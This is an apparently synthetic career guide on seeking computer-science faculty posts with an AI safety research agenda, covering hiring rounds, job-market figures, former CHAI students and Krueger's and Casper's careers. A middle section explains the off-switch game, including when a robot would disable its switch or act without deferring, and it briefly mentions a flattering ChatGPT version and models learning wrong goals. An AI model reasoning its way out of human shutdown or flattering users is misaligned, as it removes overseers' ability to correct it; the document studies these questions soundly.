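# Getting hired as computer-science faculty with an AI safety research agenda

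## How departments hire, and which safety researchers they have hired

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, including catastrophic harm. Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making systems act as their users or society intend. Much of this work happens in companies and nonprofits, but some people who wrote their doctorates on it have become professors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell at MIT, Jaime Fernández Fisac at Princeton and Stephen Casper at Harvard. They took tenure-track posts, which usually begin at the rank of assistant professor. After some years, the university reviews the professor's research, teaching and service and decides whether to grant tenure, which is permanent academic employment.

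Safety researchers go through the same yearly hiring round as every other computer scientist, but few of them have written about it. The useful accounts of how it works come from people in neighbouring fields. One of the most candid is *Reflections on the CS academic and industry job markets (part 1)* by Rowan Zellers, who works on language and computer vision and applied in 2021–22 while finishing a doctorate at the University of Washington. It describes the round month by month, up to the wait for decisions. Zellers eventually joined OpenAI.

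### The search, step by step

A search starts when a dean or provost lets a department fill a post. The department then forms a hiring committee of professors, who screen applicants and recommend whom to interview and hire. The central administration stays involved. At Worcester Polytechnic Institute, for instance, the provost's office helped write the university's *Faculty Search Resource Guide* (2026), which begins with how to form the committee and what task to give it.

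A job advertisement often shows what the department wants. The University of Maryland's *Assistant Professor, Associate Professor, Professor*, which advertised posts starting in July 2026 or later, invited candidates of any rank but especially encouraged those in cybersecurity and computer systems. Someone outside the favoured areas can still apply, but their chances are probably lower.

Applicants then assemble a file. The University of Texas at Austin, in an advertisement on the CSTA job board, asks for a cover letter, a CV, a research statement, a teaching statement, selected publications and at least three reference letters. The research statement covers an applicant's past work and plans for the coming years, and Zellers found it the hardest part to write. He worked on his statements from August to November, with a first deadline of 30 November. He also needed four letters, two from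 his advisers and two from other senior researchers. Applicants normally don't see these letters. The letters matter a good deal because they show the committee how an expert ranks the applicant against others at the same stage.

Departments reject most applicants at this stage, before anyone has spoken to them. A well-known department can receive several hundred applications for a post but can bring only a handful of people to campus. Committee members read the applications and make a long list, and many then hold short video calls. Zellers's calls took place between December and February and lasted about 30 minutes, with one to six professors on each. Much of the conversation seemed scripted, which he attributed to university rules on treating candidates alike. The professors also wanted to know whether he would really move.

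Zellers received his first invitation to a campus visit in early January, and his visits ran from February to April. During a visit, the wider department takes over from the committee in judging the candidate. The candidate gives a job talk, which is a research lecture to the whole department. Zellers planned his for 40 to 45 minutes, and questions added another five or ten. Individual meetings with professors take up most of the remaining time, and the candidate also meets with students and with the department chair or a dean. Zellers counted 160 one-on-one interviews over the season, many with people far from his own area. After his first talk, the chair complained that he had not defined "commonsense", so he added a definition.

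After the last visit, the committee reports to the department, and in most US departments the professors meet to discuss the candidates and vote. The vote is usually a recommendation, which the chair takes to the dean. The dean approves the offer and its terms, including the start-up package (the money, equipment and student support a university gives a new professor). Voting rules differ between departments, and candidates rarely learn how the vote went.

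Departments also struggle to fill posts, often because candidates reject their offers. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition*, part of its yearly Taulbee Survey of PhD-granting departments in the United States and Canada, reports that departments tried to fill 388 assistant-professor posts in 2025 and filled 303, or 78%. In 98 responses explaining why a post of any rank or type had stayed empty, 46% cited rejected offers and 21% cited the lack of a candidate who met the department's goals. This is probably because departments make offers to the same few people, who can each accept only one. Other candidates wait, and many try again. The robotics researcher David Paulius, who calls the process "very stochastic", wrote *Tips for the Faculty Job Search* during his third search, when he had had several interviews but had not yet found a post.

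Most British universities have no American-style tenure track. A new lecturer typically gets a permanent contract with a probation period. An appointment panel makes the choice without a department vote, and may interview the whole shortlist in a day or two. Canadian universities have tenure, and their searches look much like American ones, but immigration rules generally require them to give priority to citizens and permanent residents. Zellers applied to a few places in Canada and Europe whose process resembled the American one, and he warns that many universities outside the United States had far earlier deadlines.

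### How many posts there are

Advertised tenure-track posts in computer science have fallen by about a third in two years, while AI's share has risen. Craig Wills of Worcester Polytechnic Institute counts these advertisements each year. His *Analysis of Current and Future Computer Science Needs via Advertised Faculty Searches* (2024) found 423 institutions trying to fill 865 posts. For 2026, Academic Jobs' *AI and Tech Roles Dominating Faculty Searches in Higher Education* gives a second-hand figure of 588 posts at 311 institutions. AI, data mining and machine learning made up 29% of these, the highest share on record, or roughly 170 posts nationwide. Security made up another 21%. Wills cautions that advertised searches do not translate directly into hires.

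Some departments advertise for something close to AI safety. Academic Jobs Online's *Job Listings* page lists one post under "Security and Trustworthy AI" and four under machine learning. Most safety researchers will probably compete with researchers from all of machine learning for general AI posts, or for security posts if their work fits.

That competition is growing. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs* reports that the departments it follows from year to year awarded 16% more computer-science doctorates in 2025 than in 2024, a record. Of 1,515 new US computing PhDs whose next job was known, 62% went to industry and 32% to academic jobs, most of which are not tenure-track. Among 218 new assistant professors for whom departments reported a previous position, only 17% came straight from a PhD, while 38% came from a postdoc (a temporary research job after the doctorate)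 and 34% from another university.

Departments also shrank in 2025. The Computing Research Association found fewer assistant, associate and full professors than a year earlier, the first time all three ranks had fallen together since its comparison begins in 2020. The number of assistant professors fell 6.6%. Departments in the same survey expected to have 11.5% more assistant professors the following year, but that forecast is hard to rely on. It reflects what department heads hoped to get approved, and the association collected the data during the 2025–26 academic year, before the latest enrolment figures came out.

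### Whether falling enrolment is cutting hiring

The National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrolment data, reported in October 2026 that undergraduate enrolment in US computing programmes was down more than 12% that fall. College enrolment as a whole was flat, according to The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master's Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026). Enrolment in four-year computer-science programmes had also dropped the year before, from 232,539 students in 2024 to 206,442 in 2025, according to MarketWatch's *Colleges raced to build massive computer-science departments* (2026).

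Student numbers could affect hiring because deans grant posts partly to cover teaching, and because tuition pays for those posts. The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* shows that total enrolment in computer-science master's programmes fell by roughly 26% in 2025, with immediate consequences for departments' revenue. Professors at several institutions told MarketWatch that their departments had scrambled to hire when interest peaked around 2023 and now had more instructors than they needed. A university cannot easily move tenured professors to another subject, so the easiest adjustment is to hire fewer new ones.

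Some departments are still hiring. At Northwestern University, the number of incoming majors has started to shrink, but the chair is trying to hire three more professors because students from other subjects want AI courses, according to an August 2026 Associated Press story (*At colleges, the AI boom means everyone wants to dabble*, Taylorville Daily News). Purdue University announced 11 new computer-science faculty in September 2026 (*11 New faculty members join Purdue CS*). *Colleges made deep staff cuts while adding tenure-track faculty last year* (Unglesbee, 2026) reports the biggest rise in tenure-track professors across all subjects since at least 2016.

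The timing also counts against falling enrolment as the main cause of the missing posts so far. Departments advertised the 2026 posts before enrolment dropped in fall 2026, and hiring problems had begun even earlier. Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, said that many top departments froze hiring or changed priorities partway through the 2024–25 round, which he linked to uncertainty about research funding. Research funding therefore seems to explain the missing posts at least as well as the loss of students does. If falling enrolment does reduce hiring, the first clear sign should be in the posts advertised from fall 2026 onwards, and AI posts may suffer less than others because students outside the major also want AI teaching.

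### Where one safety centre's students went

No national survey comparable to the Taulbee Survey counts safety researchers in faculty posts. The nearest substitute is the alumni list of the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a UC Berkeley research centre founded in 2016 and led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. CHAI's *Our People* lists 15 former doctoral students.

| Where they work | Former CHAI doctoral students | Number |
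|---|---|---|
| University faculty | Dorsa Sadigh (Stanford), Dylan Hadfield-Menell (MIT), Jaime Fernández Fisac (Princeton) | 3 |
| Nonprofits | Adam Gleave and Vael Gates (FAR AI), Dan Hendrycks (Center for AI Safety), Daniel Filan (MATS), Lawrence Chan (METR) | 5 |
| OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta | Olivia Watkins and Sam Toyer (OpenAI), Rohin Shah and Michael Dennis (Google DeepMind), Smitha Milli (Meta) | 5 |
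| Other companies | Thanard Kurutach (Cruise), Thomas Krendl Gilbert (Hortus AI) | 2 |

Two of three former postdocs and research fellows became assistant professors, Karthika Mohan at Oregon State and Erdem Biyik at the University of Southern California. The third, Alex Turner, went to Google DeepMind.

One in five is only a rough rate because the list is incomplete and some of its job titles are years old. For example, it still lists Hadfield-Menell as about to start at MIT. It also doesn't show how many of the other twelve applied for faculty posts or how often departments turned them down. Still, five of the people listed are at nonprofits, which are a major alternative to universities for safety researchers but have no separate row in the national table of new PhDs' jobs.

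The three professors on the list all began their doctorates in 2012 or 2013, before CHAI existed. CHAI gives a starting year for ten of the others. All ten began in 2014 or later, and none is on a faculty. This may be partly because they have had less time, since a professorship often comes after a postdoc or a few years in industry. But they also graduated when there were many more safety jobs outside universities, which seems at least as important. With only 15 people, the list is too short to be confident in either explanation.

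Four of the five who became professors, counting the two postdocs, had some background in robotics, and the fifth, Mohan, works mainly on causal inference. A department could therefore place each of them in an area it already recognised, whatever it thought of AI safety.

### Two careers

Hadfield-Menell took his bachelor's and master's degrees at MIT and began his doctorate at Berkeley in 2013, where Russell, Anca Dragan and Pieter Abbeel advised him. In 2016 he and his advisers published cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the first version of what researchers now call an assistance game, a formal model in which a machine helps a person whose goals it does not fully know. A year later they published the off-switch game, in which they showed that a robot is more likely to let a human turn it off if it is uncertain about the value of the possible outcomes.

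In July 2020, CHAI announced that Dylan Hadfield-Menell had accepted a faculty job at MIT and would start in July 2021. The MIT School of Engineering's notice of his appointment, *Dylan Hadfield-Menell*, puts value alignment first, as the focus of his research, and then mentions his interest in practical robotics. In September 2021, CHAI reported that his thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem*, had been published. He is now an associate professor of electrical engineering and computer science and runs MIT's Algorithmic Alignment Group. His title doesn't show whether he has tenure, because MIT promotes some professors to associate rank before making that decision.

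Fisac came to the same problems from control theory, the mathematics of keeping physical systems within safe limits. He was a doctoral student at Berkeley from 2013 to 2018, where he worked with Hadfield-Menell, Gates and others on solving the assistance game with more realistic models of people. In these models, the human acts to teach the robot, and the robot interprets her actions as teaching. He was then a research scientist at Waymo, the self-driving car company, and became an assistant professor of electrical engineering at Princeton in the summer of 2020. CHAI still lists him at that rank, but its listing for Hadfield-Menell is out of date, so Fisac's may be too.

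## Whether to seek a faculty job, and where to apply

A safety researcher who can compete for a faculty post can often get a research job at a company as well. David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher, chose the University of Cambridge and explained why in *AI x-risk reduction* (2021). "X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent catastrophe.

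### Krueger's case for a university

Krueger thought the reasons to prefer industry were good but "far from definitive". Companies have more resources and give researchers fewer other duties. He also expected a company to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), and an employee might influence how the company develops and releases it.

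David Krueger's main argument for academia was that professors train more people. He estimated that a professor could train about 10 researchers in five years, against about 3 for someone in industry. The gap would widen because some of the ten would train others. He called this a quick estimate and didn't explain how he reached it. Ten looks plausible, since he was supervising seven doctoral students at Cambridge by a later interview, *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*. The industry figure is harder to check. In an online discussion, one critic offered to bet that industry labs would train many more alignment researchers than universities. Krueger and the critic could both be right, because companies can train more people in total even if each professor trains more than each company researcher does.

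Krueger also wanted to be free to speak. He thought radical governance measures were probably necessary, and that technology companies were unlikely to support any that threatened their core business. He also argued that a professor at a top-20 university has more status than a company scientist, and that other academics are less likely to suspect a professor of being a shill. David Bau (2025), a computer scientist at Northeastern University, expects companies to sacrifice research freedom when competition intensifies. He says that students leaving for industry often tell him their employer will be different.

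Krueger's other reasons were personal. He doesn't much like coding, doesn't consider himself a theoretician, has more ideas than he can pursue alone and didn't want a boss. He preferred to spend his time managing others, writing and giving talks. His conclusion probably deserves less weight from someone who would rather run experiments all day. Krueger himself made an exception for people with a clear research agenda and a well-examined belief that it would make much less progress without them. They have a strong case for going wherever they can do that research best.

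These benefits take time. Krueger thought academia started to look clearly better than industry "within 5-10 years", so a person would need to be quite confident that AGI was very close for industry to be the better choice.

### What his critics said

One commenter disagreed about what makes a field grow. They argued that good research exposes new problems for other people to work on, which may bring in more researchers than mentoring them one by one, especially as ordinary PhD programmes already provide mentoring. The commenter also thought that early research matters more than later research, and expected to do better and faster work in industry. Krueger replied that the usual advantages of industry depend a lot on the person and the kind of research, and that he had basically ignored salary. He didn't respond to the point about early research, which seems to me the stronger one.

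 By the time a professor's first students graduate, others may have settled the questions that a company researcher could have worked on at once.

Another commenter asked about areas where good research needs a lot of computing power. In language processing, many people already believed in 2021 that industry had done almost all of the high-impact work of the previous three years. A safety-minded professor in that field might have little effect except through students who then left for companies. Krueger suggested working with companies, lobbying for large government grants and studying smaller problems, an approach he was more optimistic about than most people were. The worry persists, and Raffel (2026), in *Academic Research Does Not Exist To Serve Industry*, describes academics coming to him in despair after hearing such things from colleagues in industry. He tells them it is no surprise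 that some methods matter more or less as models grow. This is more reassuring for someone who studies why models fail than for someone whose project requires training the largest ones.

Commenters also pointed out that a tenure-track job at a top-20 university is very hard to get, probably harder than a research scientist job. This mattered less for Krueger, who already had an offer. One reply noted that the two paths are nearly the same until late, give or take two years of postdoctoral work, so a person can try for a professorship and still end up in industry. Zellers, for example, who was on the general computer-science market, describes in *Why I chose OpenAI over academia* how he turned down all his faculty offers to join OpenAI, partly because he thought he could best pursue his work there and partly because he and his partner wanted to live in San Francisco.

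Krueger said his cut-off for universities was somewhere between the top 50 and the top 100, and that he would have reconsidered academia below that. He was also willing to move anywhere in the world, which he thought made it much easier to find a good post.

### What Krueger did next

Krueger stayed at Cambridge for three years. In 2023 he was a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. That year he also initiated the Center for AI Safety's public statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He then told a panel, *Current Issues in AI Safety*, that he was returning to Montreal as faculty. He is now an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and a member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. According to CIFAR's *David Krueger*, he has held a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a government-supported research position,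 since 2025.

Krueger also founded a nonprofit, Evitable, in 2025, and announced in November of that year that it was hiring. Evitable aims to organise the public against the race to build superintelligent AI, and planned to make AI a prominent issue before the 2026 US midterm elections. Krueger is on leave from his faculty job for 2026 and is not accepting new students. In September he argued that a slowdown in AI development would not be enough (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’ if AI slowdown doesn’t go far enough*).

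Krueger's career supports the advocacy argument better than the training one. Evitable, the nonprofit he founded, lists his credentials in its appeal to donors as one of the things that set it apart, and one donor cited them as a reason for giving. But five years after accepting the Cambridge job, he has stepped away from teaching and supervision, presumably to run the nonprofit. He is also still an assistant professor, so he probably doesn't yet have the job security that he listed among the attractions of academia.

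### Rich universities with weaker computer science

Stephen Casper, then a graduate student at MIT, thought that extremely accomplished people should aim for MIT, Berkeley or Stanford. Others might do well at a university with plenty of money, talented students and strong mathematics, but a computer-science department that lagged behind the rest of the university. If the university was trying to catch up, a safety researcher could arrive during a wave of hiring and gain influence as the department grew. The first safety professor there might also face less competition for students than the fifth at a place like Berkeley.

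To find candidates, Casper took the universities that one site ranked in the world's top 60 overall, in computer science, or in mathematics. He plotted each university's computer-science rank against its other two ranks and looked for those that ranked lower in computer science. He set every rank below 60th to 61, so the plots don't distinguish a department just outside the top 60 from one far below it. He offered this only as a first look and warned that computer-science rankings don't measure strength in the areas that matter for safety.

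Commenters disagreed about which ranking to use. One recommended a site that counts publications, and another objected that it placed San Diego and Michigan above Stanford and Berkeley. You also can't tell from a low rank why a department is weak. The department may be about to spend heavily, or the university may not care much about the subject.

Commenters discussed Yale most. A former undergraduate there described interest in AI safety, including from a professor closely involved in hiring. But few top graduate students wanted to study computer science at Yale, and the undergraduates were often the stronger researchers. Departments improve slowly because good professors attract good students and grants, which attract more good professors. The shortage of strong graduate students is a serious problem for anyone following Krueger's plan, which depends on training excellent researchers.

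Casper suggested that the AI safety community could send safety professors good applicants who would otherwise have gone elsewhere. A commenter had heard that most of Krueger's Cambridge group went there specifically to work with him. If that is typical, a department's general reputation matters less in recruiting for a safety group than for most others.

The more basic objection was that few people get to choose. A commenter at Berkeley counted about 100 computer-science PhD students in a single cohort, around 50 of them in AI, and guessed that half would want to be professors if they thought it was achievable. The average student could probably not get a job even at a top-25 department. Few candidates get several good offers, and fewer still face a choice between them that depends on safety. Casper's comparison is therefore more useful for deciding where to apply than for choosing between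 offers. It may help prospective doctoral students most, since they more often have several places to choose from.

### Policy, statistics and engineering departments

Casper himself appears to have looked for both computer-science and policy posts in autumn 2025, though he has said little publicly about the search. He finished his MIT doctorate in 2026 and is now a tenure-track assistant professor of public policy at the Harvard Kennedy School, which also lists him as a faculty affiliate of Harvard's engineering school. Harvard is rich and strong in mathematics, but he didn't join its computer-science department, so his success is a weak test of his earlier proposal.

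The post fits the way his interests had changed. Casper told the podcaster Liron Shapira that around 2022 and 2023 he began to think that poor governance was holding back AI safety more than a lack of technical tools. His example was a version of ChatGPT that flattered users to a dangerous degree in 2025. By the end of 2023, he said, researchers had understood the problem well enough to prevent it, and other companies had largely avoided it. He now spends about half his time on governance and the other half on technical safeguards, especially ones that still work after someone has tampered with a model whose weights are public.

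He had a strong record in both. Shapira credited him with 61 papers and about 5,000 citations, which would be competitive in many computer-science departments. He had also done a research residency at the UK AI Security Institute and written for the *International AI Safety Report*. That experience probably counted for more at a policy school than another technical paper would have.

A policy school gives a safety researcher colleagues and students who may go on to work in government, and nobody there is likely to see an interest in regulation as a distraction. But the school will probably have fewer doctoral students who can train and test models. An affiliation with an engineering school may help, but terms vary, so a candidate should find out before accepting whether it allows them to admit and supervise technical students.

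Statistics departments are another possibility. Jacob Steinhardt and Victor Veitch both work on AI safety as statistics faculty. A statistics department may suit someone who studies how reliably models behave on unfamiliar data, or what can be concluded from an evaluation, because these are recognisably statistical questions.

Engineering departments have long dealt with physical systems that can hurt people, so a candidate there may not need to argue that safety is a proper research subject. Fisac is in electrical engineering at Princeton, and AJung Moon works on AI and robot safety in electrical and computer engineering at McGill University in Montreal. McGill's *Two McGill researchers awarded prestigious Canada CIFAR AI Chairs* describes her group as bringing established safety-engineering practice to AI. Her chair comes from the same programme as Krueger's, so at least some AI funding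 is open to people outside computer science. Engineering departments probably suit candidates who work on robots, vehicles and other machines better than those who study only language models.

Computer-science departments advertise only about 170 AI posts a year, so it makes sense to apply to other kinds of departments too. But each kind looks for different evidence of quality, and a candidate with no policy work is unlikely to get far in a policy school's hiring process.

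### Whether there is still time

Krueger's argument depends on timelines, meaning estimates of when AI will reach some very high level of ability. In 2021 he hoped AGI was at least a decade away. By 2025 he thought "the real AI" was about five years off, and the podcast For Humanity later summarised his view as "less than five years to change course". Someone who applies in autumn 2026 would normally start in 2027. The job is then a clear win under the 5-to-10-year rule only if AGI arrives no earlier than 2032 to 2037, later than Krueger himself now seems to expect.

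The situation is worse for someone who has not started a doctorate. Krueger agreed in 2021 that the range for them was more like 10 to 15 years. A bioengineer who advises people on scientific careers similarly called academia a "10-15 year crapshoot", counting the doctorate, postdoc and years as junior faculty. *Broad Timelines*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, argues that career plans should generally pay off before AI transforms the world, because plans that pay off later are likely to be disrupted.

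Krueger's reply to this, written in September 2022, about a year into the job, was that people should consider where their work can make a difference as well as which timeline they think is most likely. If AGI comes very soon, humanity may be "just screwed", so it could be better to prepare for cases where there is time to act.

A commenter argued that this reasoning supports the opposite conclusion. If the field keeps growing, far more people will have worked on the problem if AGI arrives in 20 years rather than five, so each person's contribution will matter less. The commenter guessed that work loses about nine-tenths of its value per decade of delay. Another person preferred a factor of three to five per decade. At the first rate, a five-year delay divides the value of work by about three, which would cancel Krueger's advantage of ten researchers against three. At the second, it divides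 the value by about two, and the professor still contributes more. Nobody knows the right rate, but the calculation shows that a delay can easily cancel the benefit of training more people.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover probably have the most leverage if the critical period is 2 to 10 years away, and that direct work does best towards the shorter end of that range. Longer timelines leave more time to build up resources, including trained researchers. A professor who starts in 2027 could still train people in time for the later part of the range.

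Another objection from 2021 looks stronger now. A commenter predicted that progress would come from software that helps build better software, and that adding human researchers would matter little. AI systems can now do much more of a junior researcher's work than they could then. If this continues, ten newly trained researchers may be worth less than Krueger assumed, although people who can judge the quality of an AI system's safety research could become more valuable.

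Casper rejects the framing and calls himself "anti-timelines". He compares AI with nuclear weapons, which were especially dangerous in the 1960s but have remained a threat since. He expects AI risk to need managing indefinitely. On that view, a long academic career is still worth starting, particularly one spent on institutions and regulation.

The 5-to-10-year argument is therefore much weaker in 2026 as a reason to start a doctorate solely to become a professor. It is stronger for someone ready to apply now, because some of the benefits come early. Krueger initiated the extinction statement about two years after joining Cambridge, well before a professor's first students would normally have finished. Applying to companies in the same season also limits what a candidate loses if no university makes an offer. For anyone who mainly wants more professors working on safety soon, the bioengineer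 suggested persuading existing professors as a quicker route.

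## Presenting safety research in the application and the job talk

Most professors who vote on a safety candidate work on something else, such as databases or graphics. They will usually want to know whether the research is computer science, whether it is rigorous and whether anyone will fund it. According to Krueger in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, most academics dismissed alignment as "very fringe" until recently. In the same article, the interpretability researcher Naomi Saphra compared their suspicion to how people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. But she also called safety research a "super, super hot topic", so candidates probably face less suspicion now than Hadfield-Menell and Fisac did.

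Funding may be easier to defend than candidates expect. Transformer reports that US federal agencies have limited interest in alignment research, but *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2017) acknowledges the Air Force's research office alongside safety funders such as Open Philanthropy. It also acknowledges the National Science Foundation, but for a graduate fellowship, which supports a student more than a topic.

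Candidates have presented safety work as a new formal problem, as part of an established field, or as an openly stated safety or governance agenda. Departments rarely explain their offers, so outsiders can't tell which approach works best.

### A new formal problem

Hadfield-Menell began his doctorate in robotics, working on combining high-level plans with the movements of a robot arm. Then Stuart Russell came back from a sabbatical worried about how to control AI, and the two discussed it for about a year before Hadfield-Menell made it his main subject. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences* (2018), he called misspecified objectives "a bug in the theory". The standard mathematics of decision-making takes the objective as given, so it doesn't address whether that objective is the right one. A professor with no interest in superintelligence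 can still see this as a gap in computer science.

An undergraduate economics course gave Hadfield-Menell a way to describe the gap. Economists study the principal-agent problem, in which, for example, an employer tries to design pay so that an employee does what the employer wants. Hadfield-Menell saw AI as a version of this problem and said in Imbue's *The value alignment problem in AI* that a big part of the research had been finding "the right terminology".

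In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) defined the assistance game, in which a human and a robot receive the same reward. The reward depends on what the human wants, which she knows, but the robot starts with only a probability for each thing she might want. At every step, both observe the world, act, and see what the other did, so the robot can learn what she wants from her behaviour.

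They then connected the new problem to known ones. Finding the best joint strategy for two agents with private information is extremely hard in general. In an assistance game only the human has private information, and it never changes, so they could reduce the problem to a standard model of a single agent with incomplete information. They also proved that doing a task well is not always the best way to teach it.

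In one of their examples, a person makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. On her own, she would make two paperclips. A robot that saw this and assumed she was doing her best would make 90 more paperclips, which are worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.04, but the robot can learn that she is almost indifferent and make 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her.

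The same four researchers applied this idea to shutdown in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The worry is that a robot told to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. In the game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or tell a person what it plans to do and let her decide. Suppose the action is worth +10 to her with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and only she knows which.

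| Robot's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to the person | +10 (she allows it) | 0 (she switches the robot off) | 6 |

Deferring is worth 4 more than acting at once, so the robot has a reason to leave the switch alone even though nobody has programmed it to value obedience.

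This result assumes that the robot's goal is to benefit the person and that it is uncertain whether the action would help or harm her. It also assumes that she knows what the action is worth and chooses accordingly, that the robot loses nothing by asking her, and that she is its only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what it needed and then decide for itself.

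People also make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, deferring is worth 6(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 6 − 10*e*. With a 10% error rate that is 5, and with a 40% error rate it is 2, the same as acting at once. Above 40%, the robot should act without asking her. This threshold falls as the robot becomes more confident that the action is good. If it is certain that the action is worth +10, any chance that she will wrongly switch it off makes acting at once the better choice. The original paper gives the example that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the paper's main model of human error, people make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so human error weakens the case for deferring less than it does here.

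A precise model is also easier for other researchers to correct. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extended the original off-switch game to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and called the original assumptions about both typically unrealistic. Other researchers returned to the game in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024). A candidate can cite follow-up work like this as evidence that a new problem has become a research topic.

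### An established field with safety as its aim

In control theory, "safety" was a technical term long before anyone applied it to advanced AI. Fisac's thesis is titled *Game-Theoretic Safety Assurance for Human-Centered Robotic Systems*. A common method in the field is to calculate every state from which a machine can still avoid failure, even under the worst disturbance the designers allow for. The machine can then take any action inside that set, including learning by trial and error, and a backup controller takes over at the edge.

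Jacob Steinhardt, now at UC Berkeley, did much the same in statistics. His thesis, *Robust Learning: Information Theory and Algorithms*, concerns how accurately any method can learn when an adversary controls a given fraction of the data. Even one extreme value can shift an average by almost any amount. Steinhardt was also open about his interest in safety, and in 2016 he co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which presented worries about accidents as practical research problems, such as how a robot can explore without doing damage.

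Presenting safety research as part of an established field, such as robotics or statistics, makes a candidate easy to assess, because letter writers can compare them with other people in that field. But researchers in the field will judge the work by their usual standards, and they probably won't excuse a weak theorem because it was meant to improve safety. The department may also already have enough people in that field.

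### An openly stated agenda

While Casper was on the job market, his website described his work as "technical AI safeguards and governance" and linked to his beliefs about AI risk. MATS, a training programme where he supervises researchers, divides his agenda into the same two parts on its page *Stephen Casper (Cas)*. The governance part includes critical reviews of how companies regulate themselves and of national AI institutes. The page also lists a project on finding technical ambiguities and loopholes in laws, which suits a computer scientist in a policy school.

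Casper's technical work is on safeguards that survive tampering, and he has a fairly clear way to test them. He tampers with models himself to see what harm they can then do. He told Shapira that he might leave technical work and move entirely to governance if models with public weights became ten times more resistant to tampering. A hiring committee can assess that goal more easily than a promise to make AI safe.

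Casper is also blunt about his views. His Harvard Kennedy School profile says he has never worked for big tech and never will, and he told Shapira that he wants to halt research on aligning superintelligent systems with their creators' goals. He gave that interview after getting the Harvard job, so it doesn't show how much of this he told hiring committees.

Krueger described his work differently to a funder and to his university. In a profile for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, he wrote that his work's primary goal was to increase "AI existential safety". His listed research interests included how models generalise and how to stop them from pursuing dangerous intermediate goals.

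The University of Cambridge's *How can AI safety research reduce the risks of AI?* (2023) emphasises his results more. One of his papers showed that a system can learn the wrong goal even when its designers specify the right one. Another showed that arbitrarily small errors in a specified reward can make that reward unsafe to optimise. In a simulated recommendation system, the AI made users more predictable instead of finding them the best content.

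But Krueger was open with the university about the larger worry. He told the interviewer that a system could be catastrophic if its goal was "at odds with human existence". The two descriptions differ mainly in what comes first, and a candidate probably shouldn't adapt an application more than that. Committee members can look up a candidate's other writing, and a large difference between that writing and the application would be hard to explain.

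Krueger has also called "agenda" "a very grandiose term". He said machine-learning researchers at his level or above would usually say they were pursuing a few research directions. He was already a professor by then and could hire good people and see what happened. An applicant has to be more definite, but "directions" is probably still the safer word in a computer-science department.

### How much rigour to aim for

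In 2022 Krueger argued that researchers can bring unconventional topics into academia if they treat them with enough technical rigour, by which he mostly meant formal definitions and proofs, or carefully designed, run and interpreted experiments. He thought that arguments about whether an AI system is doing "optimization", for instance, rarely become clear without one or the other.

Another researcher agreed, saying it is rarely true that you "cannot publish" on a topic, as people often claim. You just have to work harder to explain the idea and justify the claims. But they thought computer science was too dismissive of speculative and conceptual work, which they saw as often mistaken but an invaluable source of ideas. They also thought machine learning overvalued new algorithms and undervalued careful evaluation and the study of how existing systems fail. Much safety research is evaluation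 or the study of failures, so a candidate who does it should be ready to explain what their work contributes if it has no new algorithm.

Someone else replied that valuing rigour leads directly to dismissing conceptual work. The harm is easy to miss because nobody can point to progress that a field failed to make. They preferred to ask for clarity, which writing can have without proofs or experiments. Another participant suggested that a very new idea can start out loose, but that a large literature in which people keep talking past each other needs definitions. One commenter warned that alignment researchers have an incentive to use mathematics that impresses readers without supporting a useful claim.

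Krueger's advice seems right to me for anyone going on the job market, whatever its effect on the field. Professors from other areas can ask an expert whether a theorem or an experiment is good, but they have no easy way to check a new concept. Some safety work will still not fit academia. A commenter in *The role of academia in AI safety* had a list of safety projects and thought some clearly suited academia while others were "a terrible fit". Someone whose best work fits academia poorly may do better outside a university.

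Making a worry rigorous can also change the question. The off-switch game leaves out deception and physical coercion, and it starts with a robot whose goal is already the person's benefit. Anyone who thinks that the hard part is giving a system that goal could fairly object that the game assumes most of the problem away. But the game also exposed a problem that is easy to miss in the informal version. As a robot learns what someone wants, it becomes more confident and can lose its reason to defer to her. Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues followed this up in a later paper, *Should Robots be Obedient?*

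Drift is probably most likely for someone working in an established field, because reviewers there reward progress on the field's own problems whether or not it makes AI safer. A theorem about corrupted data, for example, may be of little use for understanding a model that deceives its users. A researcher can guard against this by writing down what the formal version of the problem leaves out and planning a later project that puts some of it back.

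### The research statement

Neither Hadfield-Menell nor Casper appears to have published advice on research statements or job talks, and I found no guide written specifically for safety candidates. General advice doesn't always cover the hardest parts. *Hidden Curriculum of Faculty Job Search*, by a candidate who made seven campus visits, recommends tailoring the teaching statement to each university, down to course numbers, but gives no advice on the research statement.

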